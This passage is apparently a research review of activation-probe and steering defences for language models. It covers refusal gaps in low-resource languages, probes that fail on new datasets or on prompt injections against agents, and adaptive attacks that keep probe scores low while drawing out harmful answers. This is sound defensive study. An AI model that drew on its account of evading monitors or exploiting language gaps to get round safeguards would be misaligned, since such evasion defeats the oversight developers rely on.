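Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language, including their own. The table mostly supports this for Bashkir. Its negative values mean that removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. The conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. This was a larger share of the maximum possible increase than removing the Belarusian direction produced in Tajik.

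The correction also magnifies noise when the starting rate has little room to rise. After the Tajik direction is removed, Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for Tajik requests runs from 89.9% to 94.1%. This interval is only about four points wide, but it corresponds to values of Δ between −0.26 and 0.26. The addition results don't have this problem, because a high starting rate leaves a defence plenty of room to reduce it.

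The choice of layer may explain part of the failure. Ivanova read the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction aligned best with English at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction aligned best at around layers 20 to 25, so other layers may hold a usable signal. The rule of using only harmful prompts that the model tends to refuse may also have contributed. If Ivanova applied it unchanged, few Bashkir or Tajik prompts would have been left to average.

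The first row of the table matters most to a developer, since a defence would normally start from English. The English direction clearly affects refusal in all three languages, but the addition results show that adding it protects some of them much more than others.

### Whether the model recognises harm in low-resource languages

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the activations of harmful and harmless requests overlapping too much outside English, so that the model often fails to distinguish the two kinds of request. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the model often distinguishes them but doesn't act on the difference.

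The extended version of PolyRefuse covers 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten are high-resource (over 1%), seven are medium-resource (0.1% to 1%), and six are low-resource (less than 0.1%). The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused without steering.

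| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

On average, the models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. In some cases, they were much worse than average at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a request that was harmful.

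The absolute refusal rates depend on the grading method. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and graded them with WildGuard, a safety classifier, while Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the original answers. For Llama on harmful requests in Korean, the first method implies a refusal rate of about 71%, and the second gives 50.5%. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of 600 answers in low-resource languages. Most of the disagreements were over answers it had wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be a little lower than GPT-4o-mini's figures.

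To find out what the models represent internally, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction v from the ten high-resource languages together. In Qwen and Gemma, removing v suppressed refusal more than removing the English direction did, and in Llama the two had about the same effect. The team then scored requests in every language by their position along v, s = h·v.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including several in which the model refused less than half of the harmful requests. The scores still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in those languages, but harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

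### A worked example of a shifted score

A score can rank requests well and still fail as a trigger, as an invented example shows. Suppose that harmless requests in English score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, and that the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer sets the threshold at 2, about 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones score above it.

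In language A, harmful requests average only 1.5, while harmless ones stay at 0. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between the averages and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With d = 1.5, this is Φ(1.06), or about 0.86. That still looks respectable, but only 31% of harmful requests now score above 2.

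In language B, all scores fall by 2.5, so harmful requests again average 1.5, but harmless ones average −2.5.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, harmless / harmful | 0 / 4 | 0 / 1.5 | −2.5 / 1.5 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Harmful requests above 2 | 98% | 31% | 31% |
| Best local threshold | 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Harmful / harmless requests above it | 98% / 2% | 77% / 23% | 98% / 2% |

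A developer who only counted missed attacks would see the same failure in A and B. In B, moving the threshold to −0.5 restores the English performance because the threshold is the only problem. In A, moving it to 0.75 catches 77% of harmful requests but also flags 23% of harmless ones, because the two groups have moved closer together. An AUC of 0.86 is therefore consistent with having both problems at once, with some separation lost and the threshold wrong for what remains.

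With the same numbers, plain steering at a single strength works poorly across languages. Suppose there is no gate, and the model refuses any request that scores above 2. A push of 2.5 along the direction is exactly right in B, where it moves both groups back to their English positions. In English, the same push would make the model refuse 69% of harmless requests. In A, it would make the model refuse 98% of harmful requests, but also 69% of harmless ones.

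### Poor separation or a misplaced threshold

Wang and colleagues support their explanation with silhouette scores, which measure how much closer each activation is to its own group than to the other. English scored highest on every model. On Llama, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Although Yoruba scored higher than German, Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Yoruba requests forming unusually compact groups, but the scores still don't predict refusal across languages.

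Ivanova's silhouette scores fit better. On her model, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, and Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir all below 0.09. Low silhouette scores are compatible with high AUCs. The silhouette score compares whole activations, which also differ in topic and wording, while Aziz and colleagues measured position along a single direction chosen to separate harmful from harmless.

Their AUC test was also fairly easy, because the harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Borderline requests, such as safe questions that sound dangerous, would probably have been harder to rank.

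Overall, the evidence looks most like language A. Harmful requests score lower in low-resource languages, so they are harder to separate from harmless ones, and many fall below a threshold chosen for other languages.

### What a few local examples can repair

If a misplaced threshold causes much of the failure, a few examples from the new language should fix much of it. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a gated defence. A logistic regression classifies each request as harmful or harmless from its position along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. The defence adds the pooled harmfulness direction for requests classified as harmful and removes it for the others. Removing it can also prevent some mistaken refusals.

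Local calibration adjusts the regression and sets its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. The steering direction and strength stay the same in every language. Aziz and colleagues set the strength using prompts in high-resource languages, subtracting the lower quartile of the harmless prompts' scores from the upper quartile of the harmful prompts' scores.

They compared this gate with two methods refitted on the same data: CAST, which switches steering on past a threshold, and AdaSteer, which calculates a steering strength for each request. The table gives each method's selectivity, averaged over the six low-resource languages. Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points.

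| Model | No defence | CAST, local examples | AdaSteer, local examples | New gate, no local examples | New gate, local examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 63.0 | 7.8 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

CAST did no better on average than no defence. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 51.9%, but refusals of harmless ones rose by about the same amount. AdaSteer made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests. Its score probably reflects the refit as much as the method, since AdaSteer averaged 29.4 with the vectors its developers had released, though that is also below the undefended models' 34.0.

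Without any local examples, the new gate gave Qwen and Gemma most of the improvement that calibration later brought. It made Llama less selective than it was with no defence, and needed local examples to produce a gain. A developer could not have known which result to expect without testing on labelled requests in the new language, which plug-and-play defences are supposed to make unnecessary.

The result for the uncalibrated gate also depends on some local data, because Aziz and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of directions, ten, by comparing results on test prompts in the same low-resource languages. But the choice had a modest effect. Averaged over models and calibration sizes, the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 0.78 with one direction and 0.81 with ten.

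Labelling sixty-four requests per language is little work compared with safety training. In some models, calibration on one language also works for others. On Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked about as well on the others as on its own, with an average F1 score of 0.908 on the others and 0.912 on its own. On Llama, the average fell from 0.804 on the same language to 0.628 on others. If the thresholds differ between languages, the system also has to identify the language of each request, which is harder when a prompt mixes several.

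### Requests that the gate catches but the model still answers

A better threshold can't help when adding the harmfulness direction fails to stop the model from answering. Aziz and colleagues looked at the harmful requests that the models still answered with the calibrated gate in place. On Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of them. On Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model answered even though the defence had added the direction. On Llama, about half were requests the classifier had missed and half were requests it had flagged but the model still answered.

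The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests but the model still answered most of the flagged ones. Since these requests were flagged, neither poor separation nor a misplaced threshold explains the answers. The push along the direction may have been too small, as low-resource languages needed a larger one in an earlier test. Another possibility is that the later layers respond less to this direction in Amharic than in English.

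The same pattern appears in IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The gate raised refusals from 6% to 68% on Qwen, from 15% to 89% on Gemma and from 16% to 60% on Llama. Steering every request regardless of the gate added only another two to four points. On questions about local matters, such as religious tensions or separatism, the classifier missed about 3% of harmful requests, but Qwen answered 39% of them and Llama 50% after the classifier had flagged them.

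These tests used plain requests, not jailbreaks. The language of a request can already lower its harmfulness score, and a jailbreak could lower it further, so the defence would probably perform worse than these results suggest against an attacker who combines the two.

### Changing the model instead

Developers can also change the model's weights so that it refuses more consistently across languages. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, looked for "safety neurons", individual units whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by very different amounts. This may be because high-resource languages shared more of these neurons with one another than low-resource languages did, and amplifying the English ones does less for a language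 that relies on different neurons.

Liang and colleagues therefore calculate a small change to the weights feeding these neurons, intended to make a harmful request in another language activate them as its English version does. The calculation penalises any effect on harmless requests. Like AlphaSteer's matrix, the edit comes from a single calculation without gradient-based training. They call their test zero-shot because the prompts are unseen, but the calculation uses harmful prompts translated into the target languages, so the test doesn't show how the edit would work in a language left out of the calculation.

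Even with this help, the gains were uneven. On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 98 to 60 out of 313. MPO, a method that trains the model to prefer safe answers in other languages as strongly as it does in English, reduced them to 25, and combining the two reduced them to 11. In Hebrew, the edit slightly increased unsafe answers on both Llama models tested. Liang and colleagues checked that the models kept most of their ability in mathematics and general knowledge, but didn't measure over-refusal.

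Safety training in many languages needs much more data. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generate it from templates. They replace the dangerous words in an English request with labelled gaps, translate the now harmless text, and fill the gaps with harmful or benign terms in the target language. The benign versions help train the model not to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The training prompts cover 44 languages and the test prompts 60, which leaves 16 for testing whether the training carries over to new languages. They report that training on this data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal across languages.

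Their tests of existing models also show that the gap between English and other languages varies by model. Averaged over the test languages, translated harmful requests succeeded 0.4% of the time on Qwen3.5-27B, about the same as the English originals. On Llama-3.3-70B, the originals succeeded more often than the translations (13.0% against 5.3%). On Olmo-3.1-32B, none of the 200 English requests succeeded, but 13.7% of the translated ones did, so a developer who tested Olmo only in English would have seen no problem.

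## Whether detectors with fixed thresholds hold up on new data

Many harmful requests in low-resource languages scored below a threshold chosen for other languages. The same can happen within English when requests come from a new source, such as a different collection of attacks, group of users or application.

A gated defence fails when its probe fails, even if the steering direction is sound. Suppose steering makes a model refuse 95% of the attacks it is applied to, but the gate opens for only 40% of attacks. Steering then stops 38% of all attacks, and even a perfect direction would stop only 40%. Graded gates like AlphaSteer's have the same weakness. The studies below test probes without steering, but the probes' error rates show how well a gate built on them could work.

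### Why ordinary tests hide the problem

Developers usually test a probe by cross-validation. They pool prompts from several datasets and split the pool at random into, say, five parts. They train the probe on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The test prompts are left out of training, but the training prompts come from the same datasets.

Many datasets contain only harmful prompts, as AdvBench does, or only harmless ones, as does Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. For prompts in these datasets, any feature that identifies which dataset a prompt came from also identifies whether it is harmful.

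In an invented model with two numbers per activation, the first number is 4 for questions and 0 for commands, and the second is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. All harmful training prompts happen to be questions, and all harmless ones commands. The difference-in-means direction is then (4, 1), and the threshold halfway between the two groups' projections onto it is 8.5.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Result |
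|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question (familiar) | (4, 1) | 17 | Caught |
| Harmless command (familiar) | (0, 0) | 0 | Passed |
| Harmful command (new) | (0, 1) | 1 | Missed |
| Harmless question (new) | (4, 0) | 16 | False alarm |

The probe would score 100% in cross-validation, yet it misclassifies both new kinds of prompt. The model does represent harm, and a probe that used only the second number would classify all four kinds correctly, but nothing in the training data favoured such a probe.

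Leave-one-dataset-out testing exposes this failure. With 17 datasets, a developer trains 17 probes, each on 16 of the datasets, and tests each probe on the dataset left out. Chen and colleagues similarly left attack families out of AlphaSteer's fitting data, but in leave-one-dataset-out testing the harmless test prompts can also come from a new source.

### What probes learn from one pair of datasets

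In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the team that built PolyRefuse) trained probes on the last token's activation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on other prompts from the same two datasets.

They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful questions, and tested them on three new datasets. They report that accuracy dropped by 15 to 99 percentage points, but the drop depended heavily on the kind of prompt. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless dataset, Dolly, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful ones, HarmBench and AdvBench. One probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts and 1.2% of the AdvBench prompts.

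Random guessing would have caught about half of these prompts, so something must have pushed the probe towards classing them as harmless. A likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. The new harmful prompts would then have resembled the harmless training data in form, as in the invented model.

Controlled tests support the idea that the probes relied on the form of prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but only 0% to 17% when GPT-4o also paraphrased them. Individual words mattered too, as the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which include phrases such as "kill a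 Python process".

The team also showed that a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data. The usual test is therefore easy to pass, but this result doesn't show that the probes use the same cues as this classifier. The test with rewritten prompts is stronger evidence, although GPT-4o's paraphrasing may have made the prompts resemble the harmless training data in other ways.

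Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. That is a fair description of these probes, but a probe trained on two datasets that differ in form as well as harm can't learn to distinguish harm from form. A fairer test of the method would use more varied training data.

### More datasets help, but unevenly

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary harmless text and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Merging two similar datasets left 17 for testing, and 11 of these contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones.

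On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The gap was about the same for Gemma-3-27B and roughly twice as large for two small Qwen3.5 models. These AUCs pool scores from 17 separately trained probes, and those scores may be on different scales. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a change of scale instead of worse ranking, though a change of scale is just as damaging to a defence with a fixed threshold.

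The more varied training data seem to have helped. With a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of its training data. On the same model, the probes by Wang, Wei and colleagues caught at most 42% and 29%. Some of the improvement on AdvBench may come from HarmBench, a similar collection that stayed in the training data for that test.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. It compared five probe designs: a linear probe on the last token of the user's message, one on the average of the last 16 tokens, and three that combine information from the whole message. The table shows accuracy on some of the left-out datasets at a threshold of 0.5.

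| Left-out dataset | Fomin's linear probe | Five designs (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard (mixed prompts) | 96.7% | 94.4–97.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 90.8% | 87.5–99.2% |
| Qualifire (mixed prompts) | 77.8% | 75.0–77.1% |
| Jayavibhav (half injections) | 69.1% | 72.5–76.7% |
| BIPIA (injections in emails, code and tables) | 63.1% | 32.9–58.5% |
| AgentDojo (injections against agents) | not tested | 21.7–84.0% |

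Averaged over all prompts, the five designs had similar accuracy, from 77.5% to 82.1%, but each design's accuracy varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points. Every design flagged as malicious more than 97% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. The design with the best overall accuracy caught few of the AgentDojo attacks, so a developer can't safely choose a design by its average accuracy.

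The choice of model can matter as much. On InjecAgent, another set of prompt injections against agents, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on Qwen3.5-2B detected none.

A new threshold would recover only part of the loss. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each left-out dataset that contained both attacks and harmless prompts, so that 1% of the harmless prompts raised a false alarm. The linear probe then caught an average of 38.9% of attacks, compared with 97.4% in cross-validation. The scores for attacks and harmless prompts had moved closer together, as they did for language A in the earlier example.

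Removing information about the dataset from the activations did not close the gap. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activation 89% of the time, and then removed the 16 directions that revealed most about the dataset. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Detection of one set of email injections rose by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent fell by 34, presumably because some of the removed directions also helped the probe recognise attacks. Six other standard methods for improving generalisation also failed to close the gap, and the best gained only 0.7 points.

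### Typing errors and where the probe reads

Changes too small to affect the meaning of a message can also lower a probe's score. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 ordinary typos to each message. Most were near the end, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed most of the drop in detection.

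Typos near the end of a message most affect a probe that reads only the last token, because a typo's effect on the activations fades quickly. A single typo rotates the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect drops below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The four designs that read more than one token lost less than a point. When David and colleagues put typos in every second word, the linear probe lost 7 points, the two best designs lost about 4, and a design that averages over the whole message lost 17.

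Two repairs made the linear probe better at detecting misspelled attacks. Training it on messages with random typing mistakes raised detection to 93.8%. Detection reached 98.7% when the probe instead read the activation at the end of about 30 tokens of neutral text, which were added after the user's message and discarded before the model answered. For this second repair, the developer has to retrain the probe once to read at the new position, but doesn't need to know in advance which typing mistakes users will make.

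The extra text also raised average detection on left-out datasets from 38.9% to 47.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), David and Fomin studied what this text should contain. They used 13 datasets and three models, including Llama-3.1-8B again, and left out one dataset at a time. The table shows the average change in AUC compared with adding no text, in points out of 100.

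| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request to label the message "A" or "B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| A request to label it malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model to classify the message improved the probe's performance on Llama and Gemma, even when the labels were meaningless. On Qwen, the probe's score was already close to the maximum. The gains were largest on datasets where the original probe did poorly. On Llama, for example, the AUC for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91.

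This is evidence that a fixed addition can make a probe generalise better without any data from the new source. But David and Fomin describe the gain as better ranking, "not recalibration", so the old threshold may still be wrong. The wording also has to be chosen, and on Llama the instruction to read carefully cut the AUC from 83 to 63 for Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password. Fomin is an author of all three leave-one-dataset-out studies discussed here, so replication by another team would be useful.

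### Comparing each attack with a clean copy

Testing a detector on a dataset left out of training doesn't reveal a flaw that every dataset shares. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found such a flaw in tests of AI agents. They used six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, an office, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency.

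The standard test for injection probes compares the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversation. Probes had a median AUC of 0.99 on this test. But Kale and Vishwanath also trained a classifier on just seven numbers, such as how many messages had passed and how long the latest tool output was, and it had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the text or the model. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and usually add text, so a probe can pass the test by tracking features like these without detecting the injection itself.

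A fairer comparison pairs each attack with a clean copy, which is the same moment in the same task without the injected text. On these pairs, the median AUC fell to 0.87. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 80% of the clean copies. They also flagged 98% of "look-alikes", which are harmless notices formatted like an injection.

To repair the probes, Kale and Vishwanath add matched negatives (clean copies and look-alikes) to the training data. They tested this on applications seen in training and on new ones. Each table cell gives the median over the six models, first for the standard probe and then for the repaired one.

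| Measure | Familiar applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, attack against clean copy | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| Clean copies flagged | 80% / 17% | 70% / 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% / 11% | 94% / 10% |
| Attacks without special formatting flagged | 98% / 96% | 95% / 58% |
| Successful attacks flagged, stricter threshold | 79% / 95% | 80% / 82% |

The first four rows don't depend on the stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. An attack is successful if the agent obeyed it. The repaired probe also uses a different classifier, which accounts for most of the increase in successful attacks caught in familiar applications. The matched negatives account for most of the drop in false alarms.

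In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but scores were lower overall, and at the default threshold the repaired probe missed 42% of the attacks without special formatting. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks, while the repaired one caught 74%. A developer using the repaired probe therefore still has to check the threshold in each new application.

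It also depends on which look-alikes the developer thinks to include. The look-alikes in the training data all used one formatting style. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other styles, the repaired probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% for the style it was trained on. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that adding one attack family to AlphaSteer's fitting data did little to improve its defence against others.

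### How different six types of injection are

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, report much better transfer. Their defence reads attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For every attention head, a component that computes one set of these weights, they measure how the last token divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the data to be processed:

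ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

A linear probe on these ratios detects whether the data contain an injection. Qin, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of six types of injection and tested it on all six. In four combinations of task and instructions on Qwen3-8B, every probe had an AUC of 1.000 on every type, and the researchers call detection in this setting "essentially trivial". AUC measures only ranking, but the probes also transferred well on a measure that penalises badly calibrated scores.

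The six attack types are probably fairly similar, since each inserts an extra instruction into the data. Common methods include simply adding the instruction, putting escape characters before it, or pretending that the original task is already complete. A probe that measures the balance between instructions and data could respond to all of these in much the same way. Jailbreaks vary more, from ciphers to persuasive arguments.

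The attacks were also easy to distinguish from the harmless data. Qin, Zhu and colleagues compared attacks with clean inputs, whereas Kale and Vishwanath's probes failed mainly on harmless text that resembled an attack. Even PromptGuard, a filter that uses only the text, had an AUC of at least 0.998 on two of the four tasks in BASIS, though only 0.773 on a third.

BASIS shows that a probe can transfer very well when the threat is narrow and the probe measures something closely tied to how the attack works. It is weaker evidence that fixed activation directions transfer, because its probe uses attention ratios and the transfer test covers only one model.

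Qin and colleagues also point out that a detected attack doesn't always need to be stopped. On one task, between 47% and 100% of injected inputs failed to make the model obey, depending on the wording of the developer's instructions. A second probe, which predicts whether the model will obey, reduced rejections of these failed attacks from 100% to at most 12.4%. No more than 3.8% of all attacks both got past the defence and succeeded. The six-type transfer test covered only the first probe, so it doesn't show whether the second one works on new types of injection.

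### False alarms from real users

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are attacks, a gate that catches 95% of attacks but also opens for 5% of harmless requests will open for 95 attacks and 495 harmless requests. In a gated steering defence, the model may refuse all 495 harmless requests.

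Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC* (AUROC is another name for AUC), tested whether a threshold keeps its false-alarm rate when the prompts come from different users. They set thresholds that flagged 5% of Dolly prompts, then applied them to ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real users. The linear probe flagged 12% to 26% of the harmless prompts in these collections, depending on the model and collection.

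They then reset the threshold on harmless ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the linear probe's average detection rate over 12 types of jailbreak. The probe's training data included harmful requests but none of these jailbreaks.

| Model | AUC | 5% threshold set on Dolly | 5% threshold set on real users | 1% threshold set on real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
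| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The high detection rates in the first threshold column came with far more false alarms than the developer had allowed for. At the 1% setting, none of the four detectors that read the model's internals averaged more than 41.6% on any model.

A detector can have a high AUC and still perform this poorly. If every attack of one type scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts misses every attack. MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples, came close to this on Llama-2-7B. Its AUC for one type of adversarial suffix was 0.942, yet it caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

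Retuning a detector for the attack it missed can make it worse at detecting others. On Llama-3-8B, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored harmful examples with ones that contained this kind of suffix. Detection of the suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral-7B, the same change reduced detection of both the suffix attacks and the other types, whose average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who retunes a detector after a new attack therefore has to retest it on the old ones.

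These models are old, and WildChat's labels come from an automatic process, so some of the "harmless" prompts may have been flagged correctly. But removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed the results little. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts also carried over to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly did. A developer can therefore keep false alarms roughly under control by setting the threshold on harmless prompts that resemble real use, without any attack examples. Collecting those prompts again for each new group of users would still be retuning, though it takes little work.

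### Probes in commercial products

Large developers use activation probes despite these problems. While preparing probes to detect misuse of Google's Gemini models, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* reports that new designs helped with long inputs, but that broad generalisation also required varied training data. David and colleagues took several of their five designs from this work, and their results on left-out datasets fit its conclusion that design alone isn't enough.

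Kale and Vishwanath, citing Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, report that the company runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. They also cite work from Anthropic and another company in which placing a probe in front of a larger classifier cut costs more than tenfold.

When a probe is only a first filter, it sends suspicious material to a slower second check. A false alarm then uses computing time instead of causing a refused request, so the developer can set a lower threshold. Kale and Vishwanath estimate the workload for a million tool outputs, 1% of which contain attacks. At the default threshold in familiar applications, their standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check and the repaired one 74,000. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 for the repaired one. A steering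 gate without a second check would apply the push to every flagged output.

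## How fixed defences fare against attackers who adapt to them

Even random typing errors hid some attacks from David and colleagues' probe, and an attacker can look for such weaknesses on purpose. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or searches for against the specific defence in place. It differs from an unseen attack, which is new to the defence but may come from someone who has never heard of it.

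### Why stopping unseen attacks isn't enough

Suppose a gate opens for requests that score above 2 for harm. Different versions of a new attack score 4 on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The gate misses 2.3% of them, so a test on this unseen attack would show a detection rate of almost 98%. If half of the missed versions also get a harmful answer, a single attempt succeeds about 1.1% of the time. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

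1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate of a single attempt. With 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds about two times in three. This attacker learns nothing from failed attempts, and one who can tell which versions came close would need fewer.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, tested the same probes against ordinary jailbreaks and against attacks designed to evade the probes. They trained the probes to recognise harm in Llama-3-8B, using no jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the better designs usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. They then searched for attacks that produced a harmful answer while keeping the probe's score low. Detection often fell from 100% to 0%, while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time.

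Other kinds of defence also do much worse against attacks that adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that reword or mark up the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an automated search got past both more than 95% of the time. These defences don't steer along a fixed direction, so the result is better evidence about how defences are usually tested than about steering.

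### A stationary target

Attackers learn from each failed attempt, and what they learn stays useful because a fixed defence doesn't change. Once an attack succeeds, it keeps working until the developer changes something. If many companies use the same model with the same direction and settings, the attack may work on all of them.

Keeping the direction secret may not help much. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, rebuilt the direction of his own defence from the public model and the published procedure. The copy had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 with the original when he used the same fitting examples, and about 0.9 with a wider set.

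Some attacks require more access than real attackers may have. Bailey and colleagues' strongest attacks changed numbers in the model's input layer, which someone typing into a chat window can't do. Their attacks using ordinary text hid less well and needed a separate search for each request. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can simply switch the steering off, so the attacker who matters most here may know the model well but reaches the defended version through another person's service. Such an attacker can still succeed. In an online contest organised by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one of the two prompt-based defences and 178 on the other.

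Limiting the number of queries would also stop some attacks. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to optimise one short suffix, although an attacker can run these on a private copy of an open model. Other attacks need far fewer. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoDAN-Turbo, which refines its prompts using only the model's answers. The attack got harmful answers to 98 of 100 requests, in a median of three rounds. Adding Llama Guard 3, a fixed safety classifier, raised the median only to four, and the attack then succeeded on all 100. PAIR, which CC-Delta struggled to stop, is another attack of this kind.

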